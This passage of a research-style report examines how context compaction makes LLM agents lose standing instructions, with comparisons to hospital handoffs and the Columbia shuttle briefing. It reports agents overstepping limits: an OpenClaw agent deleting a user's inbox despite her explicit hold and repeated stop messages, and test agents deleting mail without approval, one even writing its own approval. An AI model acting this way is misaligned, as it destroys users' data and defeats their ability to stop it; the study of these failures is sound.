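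OpenAI also notes that dropping only the oldest text keeps the context window nearly full for much of the game, which can slightly impair performance. This is an attention loss, but most of the gap still looks like a handoff loss, because the model had worked out something that it could no longer access later.

### Game rules in files

If the interpretation is right, an agent should play well from short contexts once its knowledge of the game is in files. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports such a case. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's own test and 99.95% with a harness that saved every board in a log and let the model search the log and write programs. The published code creates a new agent for each round of moves, so the model's knowledge of the game has to come mainly from the files.

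This is a developer's report on its own product, and the model had tools that the Standard harness does not provide. It wrote 734 scripts for the 25 games, and a script that searches for a route through a maze helps even if memory is not the problem. Similarly, *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol with code and stored memory, against 13.3% under ARC's harness, but does not show how much of the difference came from memory alone.

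The agent keeps the evidence in a log, so it can return to an early move when it can't explain a later one, and keeps its conclusions in scripts that it can test. *PRO-LONG* (2026), which introduced the method that Strands Agents used, describes an agent that wrote a program to replay every past action and check whether its model of the game predicted each board. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a mismatch in such a check means the agent needs to revise its model.

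A prose note can't be checked this way. If a player writes that the blue tile reverses the controls, and the turns that led to that conclusion are no longer available, the next player has to trust the note or use moves to test it.

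## The deleted inbox and the instructions that summaries drop

The recaps in NVIDIA's tests carried facts about tasks whose goals stayed the same. Users also give agents rules about how to work, such as asking before sending anything. If a summary omits such a rule, the agent can continue the task with nothing in its context to show that an action is forbidden. In the best-known example, from February 2026, an agent began deleting an inbox.

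### What happened to the inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting the mail anyway. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) dates the event to 23 February, the day Yue described it on X. Fortune (2026) reported that her post had close to 10 million views by early March.

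The blogger Simon Willison (2026) republished Yue's explanation with a description of her screenshot, which shows the agent running commands on the mailbox. One command has the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued, with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue then ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of messages were lost, while the AI Incident Database records only that the agent attempted to delete them.

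The screenshot shows what the agent did and when Yue objected, but the explanation of the cause is her own. She said the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she concluded that the agent lost her instruction then. The screenshot doesn't include the summary the agent continued from, so it can't confirm this. One command mentions a "keep list" of messages to spare. The list would fit her explanation if the agent had kept its plan but lost the need for permission, though the agent could also have made the list after the compaction.

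Another possible cause is that the agent's settings files told it to be proactive. When someone suggested this, Yue replied that she had deleted all such lines she could find but might have missed something. The agent later apologized and admitted breaking her instruction, but this is weak evidence about the cause because the agent could have learned of the instruction from her complaints.

### Why her stop messages had no effect

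A lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting. It doesn't explain why the agent continued, since Yue's commands to stop came afterwards.

OpenClaw's software halts the agent at once if a message consists only of certain phrases. A test version numbered 24 February added "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" to these phrases, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The version Yue used therefore probably treated those two of her three commands as ordinary messages, though this is an inference, because the notes don't mention her. Under the new version, the phrase must still be the whole message, and "Stop don't do anything" is not among the phrases the notes list.

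According to a later version of OpenClaw's documentation, the model sees an ordinary message only after running tools finish, and in some modes only after the whole run ends. If the February version worked similarly, one command that looped through the mailbox could have deleted many emails before the model read any of Yue's messages. In that case, the harness would have failed to deliver them in time. If the messages did reach the context and the agent still deleted mail, that part of the incident was an attention loss.

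### Re-creating the inbox

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation. They filled a mailbox with 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens, most of them from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. An agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was told to review the messages and suggest deletions, but to wait for approval before deleting anything. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The simulated user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

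The researchers made 20 such histories and continued each one five times, using a different phrase each time, for 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted mail afterwards in 30 sessions. The summary dropped the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 28 of those 75 (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%).

These figures support Yue's explanation, with two reservations. The 100 sessions share 20 summaries, only five of which kept the rule, so the difference rests on fewer than 100 independent cases. The periods before and after compaction are also different stages of the job, and the agent may be more inclined to finish by deleting in the later one. No session continued past 100,000 tokens with its full history.

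When the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. In one session, it wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight messages.

### Five types of standing instruction

Wang and colleagues call a standing instruction a "side constraint". Removing it leaves the goal of the task intact but changes which ways of reaching it are acceptable. They distinguish five types:

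| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but let the user send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to a tool | Never write the user's phone number in a file |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

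They wrote three instructions of each type and inserted each one into 50 long histories, giving 750 cases per compaction method. The histories came from records of agents using tools, long research tasks, and people's chats with ChatGPT. Each was about 100,000 tokens long, with the instruction in the user's first message. They then used GPT-5.4 to check whether the compacted text still contained the instruction. A person who checked a sample of 50 cases without seeing GPT-5.4's results reached the same result in every case.

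The table shows the percentage of instructions that survived. Pi, the prompt OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences. Under Anthropic's prompt, the summary should cover the state of the work, the next steps and anything else helpful.

| Method of compaction | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less useful words) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
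| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17% average that Wang and colleagues report is a poor guide to any one system. It includes two methods that write no summary and kept almost nothing; without them the average is 23%. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model, kept most instructions in two of the three settings with the Pi prompt, even though its histories were 220,000 tokens long. The chat histories are an unusually hard test, because the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations to make each one. A summarizer might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer relevant, although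 the user had said it applied for the rest of the session.

Summaries of longer histories dropped more of the instructions. In the tool-use records, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, it was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, usually well under 900 tokens, so longer histories had to be compressed more.

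The position of the rule also mattered. In the same setting, summaries kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the rule and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. Veseli and colleagues found a similar advantage for facts placed late in a nearly full context window.

Emphasis helped a little. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded instructions in the tool-use records and 24.1% of those introduced as important and applying to the whole session. Repeating an instruction also helped, but the benefit leveled off by about 30 repetitions.

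Wang and colleagues also collected 126 rules that people had written in real reports of software problems, along with the records of agents that worked on those problems. No method kept more than 28.6% of the rules.

### Whether the agent still follows the rule

Dropping a rule from a summary has no effect if the agent would have behaved properly anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore gave models a request that tested the rule, and usually had them choose between one acceptable and one forbidden response. In a separate test with six of the rules, gpt-oss-120b could write freely and call tools. The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses in the tool-use records.

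| Model and test | No rule | Rule in full history | After compaction | Rule added after the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, two choices | 46.1 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, two choices | 44.5 | 45.7 | 59.8 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, two choices | 37.9 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 99.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, free response | 27.8 | 73.4 | 31.8 | 99.7 |

The free responses are closest to an agent's real work, and compaction reduced compliance most there. Compliance was 42 points lower after compaction than with the full history, and barely higher than with no rule at all. But compliance with the full history was already 26 points lower than with a summary followed by the rule. The test therefore shows both a large handoff loss and a substantial attention loss.

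The results for Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-E4B look different. Both models almost entirely ignored a rule at the start of a 100,000-token history, so compaction could hardly lower their compliance, and they did somewhat better after it. Part of that gain may come from the shorter context itself, since the summaries in this test had kept only 18.5% of the rules.

### Steady scores and missing rules

*Lost in Context Compaction* relies mostly on small open models and inserted rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses stronger models on tasks that last for hours. The agents reproduce research papers (PaperBench), rebuild programs from an executable file and its manual (ProgramBench), or train small language models (PostTrainBench).

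As in NVIDIA's tests, compaction had little effect on most task scores. Salle and colleagues triggered it at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest, with no measurable difference in its scores. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were just as stable. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, which scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion.

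The summaries also dropped some of the task's rules. In ProgramBench, the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93, although models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 and dropped all three in 80% of its summaries. The GPT models also compacted more often, so they produced a larger share of the later summaries, which explains some of the rise between the first and the tenth.

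Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real sessions between programmers and agents. A model extracted 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction and that were still in force, and a judge checked the next summary for each. The summaries kept 81% of them. The losses were uneven:

| What the user had specified | Share missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
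| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Summaries dropped rules of the last two kinds about six times as often as statements of what to build. Using a judge from another model family raised the overall share judged missing from 19% to 24.5%, but the pattern was the same.

Ordinary benchmarks miss these losses because they set one goal at the start, have no user who adds a rule halfway through, and grade the product at the end. The agent can also recover lost details from its files, as in NVIDIA's software tasks, but it can't tell from a half-finished program that it had promised to stay offline or leave a certain folder alone. Uncertainty absorption removes the evidence behind a conclusion, whereas these summaries remove limits on what the agent may do, which lets it work more freely.

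Salle and colleagues also recalculated the scores with a zero for every run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed flat as the number of compactions increased, but the adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below the task average with no compaction to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. However, runs with many compactions are also longer, so the agent has more opportunities to break a rule.

A more direct check compared how often agents broke rules that the latest summary had dropped with how often they broke rules it had kept. In ProgramBench, the rates were 0.6% and 0.3%. In the real sessions, counting only requirements that became relevant again, they were 29% and 19%. Both differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules in 12 runs, in ten of them before any compaction. A missing rule does harm only if the agent is inclined to do what the rule forbids, and that inclination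 was evidently more common in the mailbox than in these programming jobs.

### Ten compactions in a row

An agent that works for days may compact its history many times. If a rule survives each compaction with probability p, and each survival is independent of the others, it survives k compactions with probability p^k. For p = 0.9 and k = 10,

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A summarizer that keeps nine out of ten rules at each compaction will have kept about a third of the original rules after ten compactions. For a rule to have a 95% chance of surviving all ten, each compaction would need a 99.5% chance of keeping it.

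The calculation assumes that every rule is equally likely to be dropped in each round. In practice some rules are safer than others. Suppose half of them are under a heading that the summarizer always copies, and the other half survive each round with probability 0.8. The average survival rate in the first round is still 0.9, but 55% of the rules remain after ten rounds because the safe half is never lost. In the ProgramBench data, too, more rules survived than the simple formula predicts. The first summary kept 69% of the rules, and at that rate under 3% would remain in the tenth. The tenth actually contained 36%, even though the models that dropped the most rules also compacted most often, which should have lowered that figure.

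Independence also fails when something brings a rule back. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each compaction works on the output of the last and can only discard more. A lost rule stays lost unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes an agent whose summaries had lost all ten of the facts it needed until one of its searches happened to bring them back. The next two summaries contained all ten, and the one after that contained none. The facts survived or disappeared together, so ten rules in one block may also tend to be kept or lost as a group.

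Losses do compound with repeated summarization, whatever the exact formula. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) tested an agent that read a long document in pieces, periodically compacted its notes and then had to recall twelve facts. With summaries alone, the agent recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and it did worst when it compacted most often. When it could retrieve the original text, it recalled about 95%, however often it compacted.

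### Prohibitions that fade without compaction

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) offers a rival explanation for broken rules. Agents investigated a simulated server fault for up to 25 turns without compaction. In the second turn, they read a policy with eight rules about the form of their replies. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points.

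Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. Gamage attributes the decline to the policy near the start of the conversation receiving a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows, so the model returns to its default behavior. If the same thing happens to rules about actions, an agent could start deleting mail while the user's instruction is still in its context window.

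The evidence that prohibitions are generally weak is thinner than the paper's title suggests. All the rules concern formatting, and most of the decline comes from the rule about bullet points. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell from 100% to 53%, but compliance with the ban on the word "however" did not fall. Qwen 3.5 often omitted one of the required phrases. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of 363 trials, so the decline is not inevitable.

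Part of the cause may be that the model copies its own earlier replies. If it has included the incident number in every reply, it has many recent examples to follow, but if it slips and uses bullet points, it has a mistake to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this effect from fading attention.

To tell fading from deletion, researchers have to keep the request the same and change only whether the rule is in the context. Shiyang Chen did this with GLM-5.1 in *Governance Decay* (2026). When the rule was visible in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, the model never broke it. When a summary left the rule out, the model broke it 60% of the time. The violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, so deletion was clearly the cause. But 5,900 tokens is a short history, and the experiment doesn't rule out fading at 100,000 tokens.

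Chen also had three models write summaries for one another. With a summary by GLM-5.1, each of the three broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time. With a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, the rate was between 33% and 93%. GLM-5.1 itself broke them 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's summary, so an agent that appears to follow rules well may simply write good summaries.

Restating a rule restores it if it was deleted and moves it to the end of the context if it had faded, so a successful reminder doesn't show which problem occurred. The cause of a single incident can be determined from the text in the model's context when it acted. If Yue's instruction was in that text, her agent suffered an attention loss, but if the summary had removed it, she was right about the handoff.

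### Keeping rules out of the summary

The easiest remedy is to ask the summarizer to preserve rules, but this has a limited effect. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt asking the summarizer to keep every lasting constraint. In the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

Their better remedy uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, instead of the summarizer to identify which instructions to keep. The model checks each user message as it arrives for an instruction that would still apply several turns later, even to an unrelated question. If it finds one, the harness adds it to a separate list, which is never compacted and is appended after every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions, and in the test with two choices, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading the user's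 messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

The small model adds instructions to the list and filters out duplicates, but the published procedure has no step for removing instructions that the user has withdrawn, which is a weakness in long sessions. If a user first forbids changes to a folder and later allows them, both statements could end up on the list. Contradictions of this kind caused most of the errors in Liu's tests.

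Chen's version, called pinning, reinserts the rule's original wording after each compaction. It added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests. Harnesses can also place a rule in the system message, the developer's standing text at the top of the context, which many harnesses don't compact. Chen found no increase in violations for rules stored there, compared with increases of 50 percentage points for a user's instruction and 45 for an entry from the agent's memory. After the incident, Yue's agent reported that it had saved her instruction to memory as a hard rule. The saved rule will protect her email only if the harness reloads it after each compaction.

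None of these remedies guarantees that the model will follow instructions. In the re-created mailbox, the agent deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions just after reading the rule. The delete tool required no separate approval. A harness that runs the tool only after the user presses a button would have prevented all 13, whatever the summary contained.

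## Hospital handoffs and the Columbia briefing: the human losses measured

To compare a language model's lapses with an organization's, we need to know how much information people lose in the same situations, and why. Hospitals provide the best measurements of handoff loss, because staff hand over patients at every change of shift and researchers can repeat the exchange with an invented patient. The space shuttle Columbia disaster is among the best-documented cases of attention loss. Managers discussed possible wing damage eight days before that damage destroyed the shuttle.

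Some information is lost because people have limited capacity. They forget, run short of time and have to shorten what they pass on. Other losses occur only because several people are involved, who differ in rank, interests and vocabulary and may fear blame. One way to tell the two apart is to consider whether one person doing all the work, with the same information, time and memory, would still lose the fact. If so, the cause is limited capacity.

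### Simulated patients

Pothier and colleagues (2005) had nurses hand over 12 simulated patients five times in a row. When the nurses only spoke, all the information was gone after three handovers. When they took notes, 31% of the information was still correct after the fifth. When a typed sheet accompanied the conversation, they lost very little.

Schiavi, Mershon and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Measurement of Information Transfer During Simulated Sequential Complete Shift-to-Shift Intraoperative Handoffs*. They invented a patient with a complicated medical history who was having spine surgery, and had 32 chains of anesthesiology residents (doctors in specialist training) hand off the case. The first doctor in each chain studied the case a day in advance, answered unrelated questions for five minutes as a distraction, and then briefed the second doctor, who later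 briefed the third. After giving a handoff, each doctor answered 25 questions about the patient, worth two points each.

Half of the chains worked from memory. The others used a handoff tool, a structured report that the hospital's record system generated, but had to put it away before answering the questions.

| Measure | From memory | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's average score, out of 50 | 26.7 | 35.5 |
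| Scores below 12 | 19 of 69 | 0 of 65 |
| Clarifying questions per handoff | 19 | 12 |
| Length of handoff | 10 minutes, then about 2 minutes less each time | About 10 minutes throughout |

Scores fell by an average of four points per handoff, and the tool made no significant difference to that rate. If the first person scored the overall average of 31, the fifth would score about 15, or roughly half. Only nine chains were that long, so the drop at the last handoff is uncertain.

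Much of the loss came before anyone received a handoff. The first doctors had all studied the full case, but those who worked from memory earned little more than half the points. Those with the tool scored higher, and much of their lead probably came from having just reread the case while briefing a colleague.

The tool contained all 25 items at every handoff, so the decline in that group was in what the doctors remembered. This may be why Pothier and colleagues' typed sheet looks so much more effective. A sheet preserves information as long as people can consult it, but Schiavi and colleagues tested the doctors without the tool.

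Most of these losses seem to come from limited capacity. The doctors shared a specialty, had no time limit, could ask as many questions as they liked and knew that nobody was evaluating them personally, so rank, blame and unfamiliar terms had little chance to interfere. Another source of loss is that the giver has to guess what the receiver needs to hear. Schiavi and colleagues point out that a fact that surprises one doctor may seem obvious to another.

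The size of the losses may not carry over to real operating rooms. Banning notes probably made the memory group do worse than it would have in ordinary practice, but the simulation also left out interruptions and hurry at the end of a shift. In one study that Schiavi and colleagues cite, complications rose from 8.8% of operations without a handoff to 21.2% with four or more. Longer operations have more handoffs and tend to involve sicker patients, so the handoffs may not have caused the whole increase. APSF's *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs* counts three studies that linked handoffs during surgery to worse outcomes and a fourth that found no link.

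### I-PASS in nine hospitals

The best-known attempt to reduce these losses is I-PASS, a program for residents that Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014). *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* expands the name as illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the receiver restates the main points so that the giver can correct any misunderstanding. The hospitals also trained the residents, had senior doctors observe handoffs, and ran a campaign to keep the practice going.

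Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by errors, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, or about one fewer injury for every 71 admissions. Handoffs took no longer than before, and residents spent as much time with patients, so at least part of the earlier loss came from how they used the time rather than from a lack of it.

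Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* (2026), a software company's review of the evidence, stresses that the study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without randomization or a concurrent control group. If the hospitals also improved for other reasons, such as better software or more experienced residents, those gains would be counted as effects of I-PASS. Starmer and colleagues therefore describe the program as associated with the reductions and do not claim it caused them. Even if the program caused the whole drop, about three quarters of the errors remained, many of which may have had nothing to do with handoffs.

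Later evidence is mixed. The urban hospital pilot cites studies that found lasting improvements in safety and communication in various settings. A review for intensive care doctors, *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit*, calls I-PASS the best evidence for a standard format but warns that the program's complexity makes it hard to know how well it would work elsewhere.

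*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* describes a version of the program for orthopedic surgery. Of the 54 staff members who answered a survey, 70% thought communication and safety had improved. But rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients studied before the change and the 972 studied after it. Those outcomes have many causes besides handoffs, so the program could have prevented errors without measurably changing the rates. Schiavi and colleagues describe the same pattern in randomized trials, where better handoffs please the staff but researchers have struggled to show a benefit to patients.

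I-PASS addresses both kinds of cause. The written action list helps with limited capacity, since a doctor might otherwise forget a task. The receiver's restatement mainly helps when two people understand the same words differently. Because the hospitals introduced all the parts together, nobody can say how much of the 23% reduction came from each one.

Some handoffs fail mainly because of how staff divide the work. *Changing the nursing handover* describes a hospital unit whose 140 nurses and healthcare assistants received handovers in two separate groups. The nurses heard about their own patients at a desk, while the assistants walked around the whole unit. The arrangement split the team, and staff missed some critical tasks. Better memory would not have helped assistants who were absent when the nurses discussed a patient.

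### What the engineers knew about the foam

About 80 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing. Columbia broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), analysts noticed the foam impact on film the day after launch. Their early estimates of the foam's size and speed proved remarkably accurate, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, so a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team had to estimate it. They used Crater, a mathematical tool for predicting how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's protective tiles.

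Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this because the tool usually overestimated damage and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. But they had no experience with debris of this size. They believed the foam was 640 times larger than the pieces in Crater's test data, and a later figure still put it at 400 times larger. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but warned that the analysis was very uncertain.

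The engineers therefore did not know that Columbia would be lost, but they knew they lacked good grounds for calling it safe and that photographs from orbit could reduce the uncertainty. Their briefing concentrated on the tiles, whereas the fatal hole was in the carbon panels along the wing's front edge. A clearer account of the tile analysis would have made a better case for taking pictures, though it would not have revealed the hole.

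### The most important line on the slide

On 24 January, the engineers presented their findings to Don McCormack, the manager of the mission's engineering support room. So many colleagues came that some stood in the hallway. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which is easy to read as reassurance about the tiles. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not to the predicted damage.

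The slide arranged 11 short sentences in six levels of importance. Its last lines stated that flight conditions were "significantly outside of test database" and gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. This mismatch undermined everything above it but had one of the lowest ranks on the page. Tufte suggested retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

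The Columbia Accident Investigation Board largely adopted Tufte's analysis and wrote that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to life. Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* notes that not everyone agrees with him. One good reason for caution is that McCormack did not show the slides when he briefed the senior managers an hour later. Some people received them by e-mail, but a slide's layout can't directly explain how managers reacted to a spoken summary.

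### From forty minutes to three

The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, even after they had shortened it to fit the schedule. McCormack's summary took about three minutes. The table shows how each version described the uncertainty.

| Version | What remained of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 7 a.m. | The point of impact was unknown, and the foam was far larger than anything in Crater's data |
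| McCormack's summary to managers | "A lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but nothing about the limits of Crater |
| Restatement for people on the telephone | None, only the belief that there was no burn-through and no threat to the flight |
| Mission log, 8:59 a.m. | Only the word "appears" before the conclusion that the flight was safe |
| Official minutes | No mention of the foam |

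The second version left out the first's comparison with Crater's test data, a handoff loss of the kind March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. Another part of the failure was an attention loss, because the managers heard that the analysis was uncertain and that one case was unfinished, but nobody asked a technical question or requested a written analysis. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, responded by asking whether the damage would mean only replacing tiles after landing.

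Ham had also received a warning two days earlier, when she asked by e-mail whether foam was too light to endanger the shuttle. Lambert Austin, who headed systems integration, began his answer with "NO" and explained that foam damage could lead to structural failure during re-entry. He named the carbon panels among the most critical areas. The Board concluded that the senior managers had asked the right question and recognized the danger, but hardly followed up.

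Simon's point that attention is scarce explains some of this. The foam was the third topic at the meeting, and the managers had plenty of other business. But they had also left themselves less time by meeting only five times in 16 days, when shuttle rules required the team to meet every day. The managers already had a conclusion when McCormack presented the analysis, because another official had reported early in the meeting that he had told the astronauts there were no concerns about the impact.

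### The pictures nobody took

Engineers and photo analysts made three separate requests for pictures of the wing. On 22 January, a shuttle manager asked the military to start preparing to take them. Ham then called several colleagues to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. None of the people she called had requested the pictures, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes.

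The engineers thought this answered their own request, although it was partly a response to someone else's. One of them had learned that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked what that meant, most team members shrugged. They would have had to show that the damage was dangerous to prove the need, and they needed the pictures to show that.

Rank made it harder for engineers to object. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he did not send it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. Other engineers told the Board that they feared ridicule if they spoke up. The engineers had also sent their formal request through their own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers treated it as something the engineers wanted rather than something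 the flight needed.

The managers had their own reasons for not pursuing the matter. Ham worried that turning the shuttle for a photograph would interrupt its scientific experiments, and managers were already considering how the foam might affect the launch schedule. A tile expert they trusted kept telling them the damage was a maintenance problem. Some managers also believed that nothing could be done about serious damage. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to learn how good the military's pictures could be.

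### Which causes one person would share

For Columbia, the thought experiment in the table is whether an engineer who did the whole analysis and had the power to order pictures would have met the same obstacle.

| Obstacle | Kind of cause | Would one person have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Little time to review a long analysis | Limited capacity | Yes, with so much other business |
| Six levels of headings that buried the main caveat | Limited capacity | Partly, if she later relied on the slide instead of her memory |
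| Three minutes to brief the managers | Both | No, because she would have had nobody to brief |
| Confusion over who had asked for pictures | Several people | No |
| "Mandatory need" | Several people | No |
| Fear of ridicule and of going over a superior's head | Several people | No |
| Managers' concern for the schedule | Several people | Partly, since she would have had to weigh it herself |

Two important causes do not fit either group. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and over the years managers had stopped seeing it as a serious threat. A single engineer with the same experience might have become just as complacent. One person working alone could also have made the engineers' misjudgment in discounting Crater's prediction.

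The Board's evidence is much richer than a laboratory test's, but it comes from one accident, and the investigators knew how the flight had ended. They could reconstruct who told whom what, but they could not measure how much each obstacle mattered, because they could not rerun the mission with a better slide or a bolder engineer.

The dates suggest that rank and confusion mattered more than the condensed briefing. At the Board's request, NASA studied whether another shuttle, Atlantis, could have rescued the crew. It found that a rescue would have been difficult but feasible if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight that the damage was potentially catastrophic. The first request for pictures came on the second day. NASA withdrew its request to the military on the seventh, and the engineers did not present their slide until the ninth.

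## One agent against a team of agents

If one engineer had done the whole Columbia analysis and could have ordered the photographs herself, she would not have needed to brief anyone. A theorem from information theory implies that such a person, or a single AI agent, can in principle do at least as well as a team that works from summaries. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show when this holds for language models in practice.

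### The data processing inequality

Suppose one of four valves in a plant is leaking, all four are equally likely, and a technician's log shows which one it is. Call the leaking valve Y and the log C. The mutual information I(Y;C) is how much reading the log reduces uncertainty about the valve, measured in bits. Each bit halves the possibilities, so the log provides 2 bits. The technician then tells her manager only that the leak is in the east wing, which has two of the valves. This message, M, provides 1 bit, and a manager who has only this message will name the right valve half the time.

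The data processing inequality states that if the technician writes M from C alone, then

I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C)

However she words her message to the manager, it can't provide more information about the valve than the log does. The lowest error rate achievable with the log is therefore never higher than the lowest achievable with the message, as Tran and Kiela (2026) prove in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Anyone who has the log could write the same message and then guess as the manager would.

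The condition "from C alone" matters because if the technician inspects the valves before writing, her message may contain information that isn't in the log. The two sides can also be equal. "Valve 3 is leaking" keeps all the log's information about which valve is leaking, but it won't help a manager who later asks when the leak began. How much a message loses depends on the question, which the writer often doesn't know yet.

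The inequality applies equally to a colleague reading a briefing and an agent continuing from its own summary, so a single agent loses its theoretical advantage over a team when it compacts its history. One model's results under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a single agent can lose this way.

If the log remains searchable, the reader has both M and C, and I(Y;M,C) = I(Y;C). The ceiling returns to 2 bits, whether the reader is a colleague or the agent itself, but the reader still has to find the relevant part of the log.

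The mutual information between a text and its summary measures how much the summary keeps. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) reports that this measure strongly predicted how well a second model could answer from the summary. Summaries by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model were 4.6 times as concise as those by the 1.5-billion-parameter version and carried 5.5 times as many bits per token, so they held roughly 20% more information in total.

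However, the inequality describes the best possible reader. A list of 10,000 payments contains all the information in a note that gives only their total, but a reader who makes mistakes in long sums will do better with the note. Whether one agent beats a team therefore depends on how well it uses the information in its context.

### One agent and five kinds of team

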